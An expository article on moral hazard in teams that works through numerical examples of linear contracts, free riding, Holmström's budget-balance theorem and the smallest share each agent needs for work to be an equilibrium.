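# Linear contracts and moral hazard in teams: how large each agent's share must be for work to be an equilibrium

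## What does the principal see, and what is a linear contract?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies delegated work. One party, the principal, owns a project and collects its reward, while another, the agent, does the work and bears its cost. The principal usually cannot observe the agent's effort, so it has to pay for results instead. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard, which arises when effort is costly to the agent, benefits someone else and cannot be observed.

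Teams make the problem harder. When several agents work on one project and the principal sees only how it turned out, the principal cannot tell from the result who worked and who didn't. A simple remedy is for the principal to promise each agent a fixed fraction of whatever the project brings in. This is a linear contract, and the fraction is the agent's share. The theory of moral hazard in teams studies how large the shares must be before each agent prefers to work when the others work, and how much of the reward then remains for the principal. Bengt Holmström wrote the classic paper on the subject in 1982. Computer scientists began working on it in the 2000s, largely because choosing and paying a large team is a hard computational problem.

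### What stays hidden

*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) begins with a website owner who hires a designer through a freelancing platform for a flat fee. The designer collects the fee whether the site is excellent or just passable, and the owner cannot tell how much effort went into it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) finds the same structure between lawyer and client, doctor and patient, and chief executive and board. He cautions against taking the word "effort" too literally, since it stands for any service that the agent finds costly to provide.

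Effort can be visible and still count as hidden. In *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency*, Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2014) also count effort as hidden if nobody can measure it precisely, if checking it costs too much, or if a court would not enforce a contract that depended on it. A manager may know who slacked and still be unable to base anyone's pay on it. Their example is a computer network, where a sender can see whether a packet of data arrived but not how much bandwidth or priority each router gave it.

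The principal cannot reliably infer effort from the result, because luck also affects it: real projects fail despite good work and sometimes succeed without it. If a project succeeded exactly when the agent worked, the result would reveal the effort, and a wage paid only on success would solve the incentive problem. Holmström lists the absence of uncertainty among the cases in which hidden effort costs the principal nothing.

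### The model

The standard model of a team reduces all this to yes-or-no choices. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which a principal owns a project worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Agent *i* either works, at a cost *c_i*, or shirks, at no cost. If *S* is the set of agents who work, the project succeeds with probability *f(S)*. Because success is worth 1, *f(S)* is also the expected reward, so *f* is called the reward function. Adding an agent to *S* never lowers *f(S)*, and if nobody works the project fails, so *f* of the empty set is 0.

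The principal first announces what each agent will receive. Each agent then decides on his own whether to work. Chance determines whether they succeed, and the principal sees the result and pays accordingly. Everyone knows the costs, the reward function and the contract, so the principal lacks only the knowledge of who worked. This is a strong assumption, but it separates the problem of motivating agents from the problem of finding out what they can do.

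A contract in this model states what each agent receives after success and after failure. Neither payment may be negative, a restriction called limited liability, so the principal cannot fine the agents. A linear contract gives agent *i* a share *α_i* of the realised reward, which is *α_i* after success and nothing after failure. The same rule works for projects with many possible results, so an agent with a share of 0.2 earns 200 when the project brings in 1,000 and 2,000 when it brings in 10,000. With only two results, the principal loses nothing by using a linear contract, because paying an agent after failure weakens his reason to prevent it.

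### One agent

Suppose a single agent can work at a cost of 0.1 on a project that yields a reward of 1 if it succeeds. The project succeeds with probability 0.5 if he works and fails for certain if he shirks. A flat fee gives him no reason to work, since he receives it either way. With a share of 0.1, his expected payment from working is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which does not cover his cost. With a share of 0.2, it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals his cost, so he is willing to work. The principal keeps the other 0.8 of the reward, worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in expectation. A larger share would not make success more likely. With a share of 0.5, the agent still works, but the principal's expected payoff falls to 0.25.

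At a share of exactly 0.2, the agent is indifferent between working and not working, and the usual convention is that he does what the principal prefers. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, defend this convention by arguing that a tiny change in the contract would remove the tie. A share of 0.201 makes the agent strictly prefer to work and costs the principal 0.0005 more.

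The arithmetic also assumes that the agent is risk-neutral. He values an even chance of 0.2 at 0.1, whereas many people would want a premium for the risk. In Holmström's early models the agent dislikes risk, and the principal has to balance the incentive against the burden of an uncertain income. Work on shares in teams mostly drops risk aversion and relies on limited liability instead. The model needs either risk aversion or limited liability, because otherwise the principal could sell the project to the agent. The price would be 0.4, the expected reward of 0.5 minus the agent's cost of 0.1. The agent would then work, because he would own the whole reward, and he would break even on average. But half the time he would have paid 0.4 and worked for nothing. Limited liability rules out this sale because it forbids any contract that can leave the agent paying the principal.

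The ban is harmless here, since the principal gets 0.4 either way. It matters when the project can succeed without the agent's effort. Suppose the project has a 0.25 chance of success if he shirks, and still 0.5 if he works. A share of 0.2 is no longer enough, because working now raises his expected pay by only 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. He needs a share of 0.4. His expected pay is then 0.2, twice his cost, and the principal keeps 0.3, where a sale would have brought in 0.4. The agent's rent, meaning his expected pay minus the cost of effort, is 0.1. He gets it because shirking would still give him an expected pay of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

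### Two agents

In a team, a colleague can take the place of luck. Suppose that an author hires two proofreaders to check the same page in a shared file. The page contains one serious mistake, and each proofreader who reads carefully catches it with probability 0.5, independently of the other. One careful reader therefore gives a success chance of 0.5 and two give 0.75. The author sees only whether the printed page is free of the mistake. Careful reading costs each of them 0.1, as before, and the author offers each a share of 0.3. Their expected pay minus cost is as follows, with the first proofreader's figure first:

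| | Second works | Second shirks |
|---|---|---|
| First works | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.05 and 0.15 |
| First shirks | 0.15 and 0.05 | 0 and 0 |

If the second proofreader shirks, the first does better by working (0.05 against 0). If the second works, the first does better by shirking (0.15 against 0.125). So whether a share of 0.3 is enough depends on what the other proofreader does. With a single agent, it was enough to find his best choice. With several, as Feldman (2025) stresses in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, each agent's best response depends on what the others do, so a prediction has to cover all of them at once.

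The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a choice for every agent such that no agent gains by deviating alone. Here the equilibria are the two cases in which exactly one proofreader reads carefully. Both working is not an equilibrium, since either would gain by shirking. Both shirking is not an equilibrium either. The author therefore promises away 0.6 of the reward and gets only one careful reader.

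In general, a set *S* of working agents is an equilibrium under the shares *α_i* if two conditions hold:

- for every agent *i* in *S*, *α_i f(S) − c_i ≥ α_i f(S without i)*, so that nobody who works would rather shirk;
- for every agent *i* outside *S*, *α_i f(S) ≥ α_i f(S with i) − c_i*, so that nobody who shirks would rather work.

The share appears on both sides of each condition because an agent who shirks still collects it if the project succeeds. This makes it attractive to free ride, or benefit from teammates' work without working.

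Dütting and colleagues note that every linear contract in this model has at least one equilibrium in which each agent definitely works or definitely shirks. Agents might also randomise, and Babaioff and colleagues found that a principal can sometimes earn more by inducing them to do so. With two agents, this at most doubles what the principal earns. The gain is also fragile, because an agent who randomises is indifferent between working and shirking and so loses nothing by abandoning the plan. Most of the literature therefore considers only definite choices.

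### Marginal contribution, substitutes and complements

A working agent's marginal contribution is *f(S) − f(S without i)*, the amount the reward falls if he alone stops working. He is willing to work only if his share of that amount covers his cost. A careful proofreader contributes 0.5 if his colleague is careless but only 0.25 if his colleague is also careful, though his cost is the same in both cases.

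The proofreaders are substitutes, meaning that each one's marginal contribution falls or stays the same as more of the others work. In mathematical terms, the reward function *f* is submodular, which means that adding an agent to a set *S* raises *f* by at least as much as adding the same agent to any larger set *T* that contains *S* but not that agent. If the inequality is reversed, *f* is supermodular and the agents are complements, so each one's marginal contribution rises or stays the same as more of the others work.

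Two people carrying a piano upstairs are complements. Suppose they have a 0.25 chance of getting it there if only one works and a 0.75 chance if both do. A mover's work then adds 0.25 to the chance of success if his partner shirks and 0.5 if his partner works. With the same cost of 0.1 and the same share of 0.3, the movers' incentives are the reverse of the proofreaders'. A mover loses by working if his partner shirks, since 0.3 × 0.25 is less than 0.1, and gains by working if his partner works, since 0.3 × 0.5 is more than 0.1, so each wants to do whatever the other does.

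Whether agents' efforts are complements or substitutes can depend entirely on how their tasks combine, and not on the agents themselves. Babaioff and colleagues compare projects that succeed only if every agent's subtask succeeds with projects that need only one subtask to succeed. For example, suppose each of two routers forwards a packet with probability 0.9 if it makes an effort and 0.5 if it shirks. If the packet must pass through both, one router's effort raises the chance of arrival by 0.20 if the other shirks (from 0.25 to 0.45) and by 0.36 if the other works (from 0.45 to 0.81), so their efforts are complements. If the routers are on parallel routes and a copy is sent along each, effort still adds 0.20 if the other shirks (from 0.75 to 0.95) but only 0.04 if the other works (from 0.95 to 0.99), so their efforts are substitutes.

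Many real teams mix substitutes and complements. Two goalkeepers in a squad, for example, are substitutes for each other and complements to the strikers. In the additive case, which lies on the border between the two, each agent contributes the same amount whatever the others do, so the team behaves like a collection of separate agents.

### Where people work for shares

The most familiar linear contract is the sales commission, which pays one agent a fraction of the price. Profit-sharing schemes extend the idea to a whole workforce, and fishing crews have long used a version of it. According to the Scottish Government's *Scottish Sea Fisheries Employment Report*, most Scottish boats that fish with pots and traps deduct fuel, bait and other fishing expenses from income, then split the remainder equally between the boat and the crew. On large vessels that catch fish near the seabed, deckhands'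 shares run from 10 to 25 per cent, with most at 16. Most crew from outside the EU instead have fixed-pay contracts, some with a bonus.

Matthiasson, in *Fixed wage or share*, asks why nearly all vessel owners, in Iceland as elsewhere, pay by shares, and why experiments with fixed wages have been short-lived. He answers that owners can hardly supervise crews at sea, which is moral hazard in the sense of the model. But shares also spread the risk of a bad season between owner and crew, so the custom alone does not prove that incentives are the reason for it.

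Start-ups give founders and employees literal shares. In data from Carta, a firm that manages ownership records for start-ups, the median founding team holds about 56 per cent of the company by the time of its first large (seed) round of outside investment, and the median employee pool is 12.1 per cent. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) also shows that most founding teams do not split their stake equally, though the proportion of three-founder teams that do rose from 21 to 27.3 per cent in a year. Equity respects limited liability, because if the company fails, the founders lose the value of their stakes but owe nothing.

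Partnerships differ from the model in two ways. First, a partner can end up paying in, because under section 24 of the United Kingdom's *Partnership Act 1890* partners share profits equally and must contribute equally to losses unless they agree otherwise. Second, a partnership has no outside principal to keep part of the reward. The partners divide all of it among themselves, and Holmström proved in 1982 that this arrangement is incompatible with fully efficient effort.

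## Why do partners who divide all their revenue work too little?

Suppose ten consultants form a partnership and split its revenue equally. Partner *i* can now choose any effort *e_i* from zero upwards. Revenue is the sum of the ten efforts, with no luck involved. Effort costs each partner *e_i²/2*, so each additional bit of effort is harder than the last.

If a partner working at level *e* works slightly more, revenue rises by the amount of extra effort, and his cost rises by *e* times that amount. For the partnership as a whole, the extra effort is worthwhile until *e* reaches 1. But the partner receives only a tenth of the revenue he adds, so he stops at 0.1, whatever the other nine do. All ten therefore work at 0.1 instead of 1.

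If all the partners chose an effort of 1, revenue would be 10 and the total cost of effort would be 5, leaving a surplus of 5. When each chooses 0.1, revenue is 1, the total cost of effort is 0.05 and the surplus is 0.95, so each partner gets 0.095 after subtracting the cost of his own effort. A consultant who worked alone and kept all his revenue would choose an effort of 1 and get 0.5 after the same subtraction. In this example, people produce no more together than apart, so forming a partnership only reduces the surplus. A real partnership is worthwhile only if the gains from collaboration make up for the lost effort.

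With *n* partners, each chooses effort 1/*n*, so total revenue is 1 however many partners there are. The surplus is 1 − 1/(2*n*), while the best possible surplus is *n*/2.

| Partners | Effort of each | Total revenue | Surplus | Best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 | 50 |

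A promise to work hard would not help, because nobody can check it. If the other nine kept their word, a partner who cut his effort from 1 to 0.1 would lose 0.09 in income, but his disutility of effort would fall by 0.495. Unequal shares would not help either. A partner with a share of *α* chooses effort *α*, and the surplus is 1 minus half the sum of the squared shares, so it is largest when the shares are equal. Giving one partner 55 per cent and the others 5 per cent each would reduce the surplus from 0.95 to about 0.84.

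### Why no other division works

The partners could try a more elaborate rule, with bonuses above a threshold or shares that change as revenue grows. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström proved that no such rule can bring about efficient effort, meaning the efforts that make total revenue minus total effort cost as large as possible. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the theorem, states its assumptions as follows:

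- There are at least two partners, each can vary his effort continuously, and the efficient plan requires some effort from all of them.
- Revenue depends only on the partners' efforts. It rises smoothly with each partner's effort, and returns to effort do not increase.
- A partner's pay can depend only on total revenue, because nobody can observe anyone else's effort.
- Each partner cares about his pay minus the cost of his effort, and is neutral towards risk.
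- The payments add up exactly to the revenue, whatever the revenue turns out to be. This is budget balance.

Payments may be negative, so the result holds even if the partners can fine one another.

A partner chooses the efficient effort only if he receives all of the last unit of revenue he brings in. But under budget balance, one more unit of revenue raises the partners' total pay by one unit, so two or more partners cannot each receive all of it. Border calls this argument a fake proof because it covers only rules under which pay varies smoothly with revenue. If pay instead jumps at some level of revenue, a partner whose low effort left revenue just short of that level could lose a large bonus, and the fear of losing it might keep him working.

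The full proof also covers sharing rules that jump. Suppose the ten consultants are supposed to work at 1 and bring in 10, but revenue is 9.99. Any one of them could have caused the shortfall by working at 0.99, saving 0.00995 in effort cost. Since nobody knows who did it, the rule has to deter all ten, so at a revenue of 9.99 each must lose at least 0.00995 in pay, or about 0.1 in total. But the partners still divide all the remaining revenue, so their total pay falls by only 0.01. If the rule takes a large bonus from one partner, the others receive it, and at least one of them then gains by shirking. Border shows that the same arithmetic holds in general. For a small shortfall, each partner saves almost exactly as much effort cost as the revenue lost, so deterring *n* partners takes a combined penalty of about *n* times the shortfall.

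### An outsider who takes the revenue

Holmström's remedy is to give up budget balance. The consultants set a revenue target of 10 and agree that each will receive 1 if they reach it. If they miss it, an outsider takes all the revenue.

Full effort is then an equilibrium. When all partners choose effort 1, each ends up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If one of them slacks at all, the team misses the target and he loses all his pay, so the best he can do by slacking is to make no effort and end up with 0. The outsider receives nothing as long as no one slacks.

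In principle, the partners could do without an outsider by agreeing to destroy the revenue whenever they missed the target, but Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, doubts that they would do it. If output came to 99 instead of the efficient 100, they would all prefer to drop the agreement and share the 99. An outsider with a claim to the money would gain by enforcing the agreement.

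This gave Holmström a new explanation of the role of owners. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had argued in 1972 that a team needs someone to monitor its members. Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, contrasts the two explanations. For Holmström, an owner can be useful without monitoring anyone, by having a claim on revenue that the team forfeits. He concluded that firms whose owners and workers are partly different people have an advantage over partnerships. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to his Nobel prize, treats the result as a reason for outside ownership and outside finance.

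But the target contract has a second equilibrium, in which nobody works. If the other nine do nothing, a lone partner would have to produce all 10 himself, at an effort cost of 50, to earn 1. Other equilibria are lopsided, because the target fixes the total effort but not who supplies it. For example, eight partners might work at 1.25 while the other two do nothing and still collect 1 each. Each of the eight has an effort cost of about 0.78, which is less than the 1 he would lose if he stopped. Some contracts make full effort the only equilibrium, but they usually cost more.

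Georgiadis, in *Multi-Agent Models of Moral Hazard*, describes a different way of breaking the budget. Each partner receives the entire revenue minus a fixed fee, 9 in the example. Every partner then keeps all of any extra revenue he brings in, so he chooses effort 1 whatever the others do, and there is no longer an equilibrium in which nobody works. If all ten work, each receives 10 − 9 = 1 and the outsider gets nothing. If revenue is only 5, however, each partner owes the outsider 4, so limited liability rules out this contract.

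### The outsider's interest in failure

An outsider who collects only when the team fails has a reason to make it fail. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) argues that this can make Holmström's equilibrium implausible. In the example, the outsider could secretly offer one consultant a bribe of 1 to work at 0.99. He would accept, because the bribe would replace his lost pay of 1 and he would save a little effort. Revenue would be 9.99, and the outsider would keep 8.99 after paying the bribe. The other nine would have worked without pay, and if they expected this they would not work at all.

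A more generous contract does not remove the outsider's incentive to bribe a partner to shirk. When the team narrowly misses the target, the outsider gains almost everything that the partners would have been paid. He has to compensate only one partner for lost pay, so with two or more partners the bribe is always worth paying. Eswaran and Kotwal used this problem to explain why firms so often pay for supervision when a group penalty looks cheaper.

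Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replied that the outsider can cheat only under certain conditions, and designed a payment scheme that gives the outsider no reason to cheat. The outsider also seems less strange if we think of it as a lender. In the lecture notes *Moral Hazard*, the partners borrow from creditors who seize the whole revenue if the firm cannot repay its debt in full. But an ordinary lender may take no more than it is owed. If the ten consultants owed 4, such a lender would gain nothing from a default. However, the consultants would divide everything above 4 among themselves, so each would again receive only a tenth of what he added.

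Legros raises a more basic doubt about the theory, which requires partners to give up their claim to part of the revenue. Evidence on law firms and similar partnerships suggests that partners generally share all the profit. If free riding did as much damage as in the example, it would be hard to explain why so many partnerships survive.

The target contract also works only if output doesn't depend on luck. Rasmusen's textbook points out that random variation in output brings free riding back, because a little less effort then makes success only a little less likely. Suppose that chance adds or subtracts up to 2 from the consultants' revenue, with all amounts in between equally likely. If all ten work at 1, they reach the target of 10 half the time, so each expects to be paid 0.5, which just covers the cost of his effort. A partner who cuts his effort to 0.25 still has a chance of about 0.31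 of being paid, and his effort costs only 0.03, so he does better by slacking. Paying each partner 4 for reaching the target would restore full effort, but the payments would total 40, and the team produces only 10 on average.

### Partners who fear risk

The theorem assumes that partners are risk-neutral. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that risk aversion can make efficient effort possible without an outsider, although economists usually find that it makes incentives more expensive. Under the paper's "massacre" contract, the partners divide the revenue equally if they reach the target. If they miss it, a randomly chosen partner receives the entire revenue and a fine from each of the others.

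With a fine of 1, a consultant who works at 0.99 has a one-in-ten chance of receiving 18.99 and otherwise pays 1. He receives 0.999 on average, compared with 1 for full effort. A risk-neutral consultant would therefore slack, because he loses only 0.001 in expected pay and saves 0.00995 in effort. One who dislikes risk enough would rather work fully and receive the certain 1. The payments always add up to the revenue, and nobody pays a fine as long as everyone works.

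Rasmusen proved that efficient contracts of this kind exist if the partners are sufficiently risk-averse or can lose enough money. He also considered a "scapegoat" contract, in which one randomly chosen partner pays the fine and the others share the proceeds. In the example, the average payment after shirking would again be 0.999, but payments would vary much less. The massacre is the riskiest lottery with a given average, so it deters shirking whenever any budget-balancing contract can.

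As Rasmusen acknowledges, if output were sometimes low despite everyone's effort, the massacre would punish partners who had done nothing wrong, and it might lose its advantage. The partners would also be tempted to call it off after a bad result, because until the winner is known, all of them would prefer to share the revenue equally. Rasmusen suggests holding the draw after the partners have chosen their efforts but before they see the revenue. A partner who has worked, and expects that the others have too, has no reason to object, since he expects the lottery never to take effect. Once the draw is held, the winner will block any attempt to renegotiate.

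### Partnerships that come close to efficiency

Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and Nearly-Efficient Partnerships*, kept risk-neutral partners and budget balance, and asked exactly when the theorem applies. Their condition follows from the adding-up argument. Full efficiency is possible exactly when, for every revenue shortfall that each partner could have caused alone, the amounts they would each have saved in effort by causing it add up to no more than the missing revenue. Among the ten consultants, the savings from a small shortfall add up to nearly ten times the missing revenue, so the condition fails.

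Partners who divide all their revenue can still work efficiently if they can tell from the revenue who shirked. Suppose three partners can each either work or shirk, and revenue is 10 if all of them work, 8 if only Anna shirks, 7 if only Ben does and 6 if only Clara does. A contract can then fine the culprit and pay the fine to the other two. When partners have only a limited number of effort levels, two of them would cause the same shortfall only by coincidence, so most partnerships of this kind can be efficient. If a project can only succeed or fail, the partners can't tell from the outcome who shirked.

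The condition also holds when output depends on the weakest contribution. Suppose the ten consultants each write one chapter of a report, and revenue is ten times the smallest effort. A partner who works at 0.99 while the others work at 1 reduces revenue by 0.1. His tenth of that loss is 0.01, slightly more than the 0.00995 he saves, so equal shares are enough to sustain full effort. They also sustain lower efforts, because if everyone else works at 0.5, a partner gains nothing by doing more.

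Legros and Matthews showed that many partnerships that cannot reach full efficiency can still come close to it if one partner occasionally shirks on purpose. The *Moral Hazard* notes give an example with two partners whose revenue is the sum of their efforts, with the same effort costs as before. The best possible surplus is 1, and an equal split gives 0.75. One partner, the tester, works at 1 but does nothing with a small probability *ε*. His colleague is supposed to always work at 1. If revenue is at least 1, the tester receives just enough to cover the cost of his effort, and the colleague receives the rest. If revenue is below 1, the tester keeps all of it and the colleague also pays him a fine *k*.

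When the colleague works at 1, the tester's pay exactly covers his cost at any effort, so he is willing to randomise. The tester is idle with probability *ε*, and if the colleague slacks then, revenue falls below 1, which shows that the colleague slacked. The surplus is 1 − *ε*/2, and a fine of 1/2 + 1/(4*ε*) is large enough to keep the colleague working. With *ε* = 0.1, the surplus is 0.95 and the fine is 3. With *ε* = 0.01, the surplus rises to 0.995, but the fine is 25.5, while the partnership's revenue is normally 2. The plan is also as fragile as the mixed equilibria that Babaioff and colleagues studied.

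So these partnerships get close to efficiency only if at least one partner can bear a large loss. Legros and Matsushima (1991) found the exact condition under which partnerships with random output can be efficient. They also showed that when the partners' losses are limited, efficiency depends on how much the partners can lose on average, not on how much each of them can lose. Even a repeated partnership can be inefficient. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) constructed one with noisy results in which every equilibrium falls short of full efficiency. The gap does not close as the partners become more patient, unless they give the future exactly the same weight as the present.

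Partners can do better with a little monitoring of one another. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, assumed that at least one partner can see what another does, as neighbours on an assembly line or a cooperative farm usually can. When revenue is too low, this observer loses part of his own pay and reports whether the partner he watched shirked. If he reports shirking, the unwatched partners take the watched partner's whole share. If he reports none, the unwatched partners get nothing and the watched partner benefits. The observer never gains by lying. With three or more partners, this scheme makes full effort an equilibrium, balances the budget and requires no fines. It does not help with only two, because whatever the watched partner lost would go to the observer, who could then shirk and blame his colleague.

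## How large must each agent's share be?

Unlike partners, who must divide all their revenue among themselves, a principal can keep part of it, so she wants each share to be as small as possible without tempting anyone to shirk. Shares of 0.3 were too small for the two proofreaders. When one proofreader is careful, the other can raise the chance of a clean page by 0.25 by also being careful, at a cost of 0.1, so he needs a share of at least 0.1/0.25 = 0.4.

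### The smallest share that works

The same step works for any team. If the other members of a set *S* work, agent *i* is willing to work when *α_i f(S) − c_i* is at least *α_i f(S without i)*. The smallest share that meets this condition is

*α_i = c_i / (f(S) − f(S without i))*,

his cost divided by his marginal contribution. Agents outside *S* get no share, so they have no reason to work.

Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan derived this formula in *Combinatorial Agency* (2006), which brought the model to computer science. They built on work by the economist Eyal Winter, in whose model the principal always wants everyone to work. In their model, the principal may prefer to pay only some of the agents, so the main problem becomes choosing the team.

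When agents' costs are equal, the formula gives larger shares to those whose work matters less. Suppose a designer raises a website's chance of success by 0.5 and a tester raises it by 0.2, whatever the other does, and that the work costs each of them 0.1. The designer needs a share of 0.2 and the tester needs 0.5. As Dütting and colleagues explain, an agent whose work matters little needs high pay to keep him from relying on the others. The principal might well do without the tester, since it expects to keep 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the designer alone but only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 with both.

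No share of the reward can motivate an agent whose marginal contribution is zero. If two people can each switch on the same light, and the principal sees only whether it is on, then when one of them acts, the other's action changes nothing. No share will make the other act too.

The formula gives the shares needed to get the agents in *S* to work when each expects the rest of *S* to work. They may not expect this, so Feldman treats a contract as the shares together with the equilibrium the principal has in mind. With complements, a share that is just large enough when everyone works is too small when nobody else does, so everyone shirking can also be an equilibrium. Substitutes are safer. A proofreader adds at least 0.25 whether or not his colleague reads carefully, so any share above 0.4 makes careful reading his best choice either way.

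### Why no other contract is cheaper

Dütting and colleagues proved that the principal cannot save money by also paying agents after failure. Suppose a contract pays an agent *a* after success and *b* after failure, with neither amount negative. Let *m* be his marginal contribution and *c* his cost.

1. If the agent works, he turns failure into success with an extra probability of *m*. His expected pay rises by (*a − b*) × *m*.
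2. He is willing to work only if this covers his cost, so *a* must be at least *b + c/m*.
3. His expected pay is *a* × *f(S)* + *b* × (1 − *f(S)*), which is then at least *b* + (*c/m*) × *f(S)*.

Each unit that the principal promises after failure therefore adds a full unit to the agent's expected pay, because the payment after success must rise by the same amount. The cheapest contract pays nothing after failure and *c/m* after success, which is the linear contract with the smallest share that makes the agent willing to work. As long as the rest of *S* work, each agent's choice depends only on their own pay, so the principal can minimise the total by minimising each payment separately.

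The proof relies on the project having only two possible outcomes. With three or more, a more elaborate contract can sometimes beat every linear one. The proof also relies on limited liability, which rules out fines. If fines were allowed, the author could pay each proofreader 0.2 for a clean page and charge him 0.2 for a page with a mistake. A careful reader would expect 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.1, exactly his cost of reading carefully, and a careless one would expect nothing. The author would then pay each of the two careful readers 0.1 on average, compared with 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 under a linear contract.

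### Being paid for other people's work

The difference between 0.3 and 0.1 is the proofreader's rent. At the smallest sufficient share, working and shirking are equally good for him, so his pay minus his cost must equal the pay he would collect by shirking:

*α_i f(S) − c_i = α_i f(S without i)*.

For the proofreader, that is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. His colleague alone would produce a clean page half the time, and the contract pays the proofreader for those pages whether or not he works. An agent working alone on a project that always fails without him has no such income, so he gets no rent. Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues (2012) give the same identity in *Combinatorial agency*, the longer journal version of the 2006 paper, and point out that every working agent earns a rent when a project can succeed without any effort.

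The principal keeps whatever the agents do not receive. If it pays the smallest shares that get *S* to work, its expected payoff is

*g(S) = (1 − the sum of the shares) × f(S)*.

Each agent receives his cost plus his rent, so *g(S)* also equals the total surplus, *f(S)* minus everyone's costs, less all the rents. The principal therefore looks for the team with the most surplus left after rents, which is often smaller than the team that creates the most surplus. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) shows that finding this team is computationally hard, even for some well-behaved kinds of substitutes.

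### One proofreader or two?

Suppose that the author can hire up to three proofreaders, with the same skill and cost as before.

| Careful readers | Chance of a clean page | Share each needs | Sum of shares | Author's payoff | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 2.4 | −1.225 | 0.575 |

The surplus is largest with three readers, but the author does best with one. The second reader raises the expected reward by 0.25 and his work costs only 0.1, so adding him increases the surplus by 0.15. But the author has to pay him 0.3 on average, and also has to raise the other reader's expected pay from 0.1 to 0.3 for the same work. Altogether the author pays 0.5 more to gain 0.25.

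The other reader now needs twice the share, because his careful colleague would have caught half of the mistakes he catches anyway. A third careful reader would halve each reader's marginal contribution again. Whenever agents' efforts are substitutes, adding a working teammate never raises the others' marginal contributions, so it never lowers the shares they need.

If a clean page is worth *v* instead of 1, the payment needed to motivate each reader stays the same, so each reader's required share of the reward falls as *v* rises. The author keeps 0.5*v* − 0.1 with one reader and 0.75*v* − 0.6 with two, so hiring the second is profitable only when *v* exceeds 2. The second reader's work is worth its cost whenever *v* exceeds 0.4, so the author hires too few readers when *v* is between 0.4 and 2.

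The gap can be much wider. In an example from Babaioff and colleagues that fits the two routers on parallel routes, each router now forwards the packet with probability 0.75 if it makes an effort and 0.25 if it doesn't, and effort costs 1. A sender who could observe effort would pay for the second router's effort once a delivered packet was worth more than 8. A sender who sees only whether the packet arrived should pay for it only once the packet is worth about 103. Babaioff and colleagues also proved that when the agents are alike and a single success is enough, the principal adds them one at a time as the project's value rises. If every agent's subtask has to succeed, the principal hires nobody up to some value and everybody above it.

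### Ten people looking for a ring

Shares can use up the whole reward even when nobody's work duplicates anyone else's. Suppose a guest has lost a ring that is equally likely to be in any of ten hotel rooms, and ten people could each search a different room. A search costs 0.01 and always finds the ring if it is there. The ring is worth 1 to its owner, who learns only whether it was found, not who found it.

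Each searcher adds 0.1 to the chance of success, however many others are looking, so each needs a share of 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. The owner therefore has to promise each searcher a tenth of the ring's value.

| Searchers hired | Chance of finding the ring | Sum of shares | Owner's payoff | All searchers' rents | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
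| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The owner hires five people and keeps an expected 0.25, leaving half the rooms unsearched. A sixth searcher would raise the expected reward by 0.1, and his own expected pay would be 0.06. His work would also make the other five more likely to be paid, which would cost the owner another 0.05. The owner would therefore lose 0.01 by hiring him. In general, if each agent needs a share *r* and adds the same amount to the expected reward, the owner's payoff from *k* agents is proportional to (1 − *rk*) × *k*, which is largest when the shares add up to one half. If searching a room cost 0.005 instead, each searcher would need a share of 0.05, and the owner would hire all ten and keep 0.5.

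Searching all ten rooms is efficient, but it would leave the owner with nothing and the searchers with a combined rent of 0.9. If the owner gave them the ring and they split its value equally, all ten would be willing to search. This doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem, which assumes that partners can vary their effort continuously, whereas a searcher here either searches his room or doesn't. In Holmström's partnership, an outsider with a claim on the revenue could restore efficient effort, but here an owner who wants to keep part of the reward hires only half the searchers.

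Most of the owner's loss comes from not knowing who found the ring. If the finder could be identified, the owner could pay him 0.1 and the others nothing. Each searcher would have a one-in-ten chance of earning 0.1, which just covers his cost. All ten would search, and the owner would keep 0.9. The team contract also pays a searcher when the ring is found in somebody else's room.

### Teams whose shares add up to more than one

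If careful reading costs 0.15 instead of 0.1, two proofreaders each need a share of 0.6, so the author would owe 1.2 for every clean page, which is worth only 1. Two careful readers still create more surplus than one (0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, compared with 0.35), but their rents would be 0.3 each, which together exceed the whole surplus. If the author reduced either share, that reader would stop reading carefully, and paying something after failure as well would only increase the author's expense. Fines after failure would make the team affordable, but limited liability forbids them.

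The two readers could not both work in equilibrium as partners either, because a clean page would bring them 1 to divide and they need 1.2 between them. Fines would not change this, because one partner would receive whatever the other paid after a failure.

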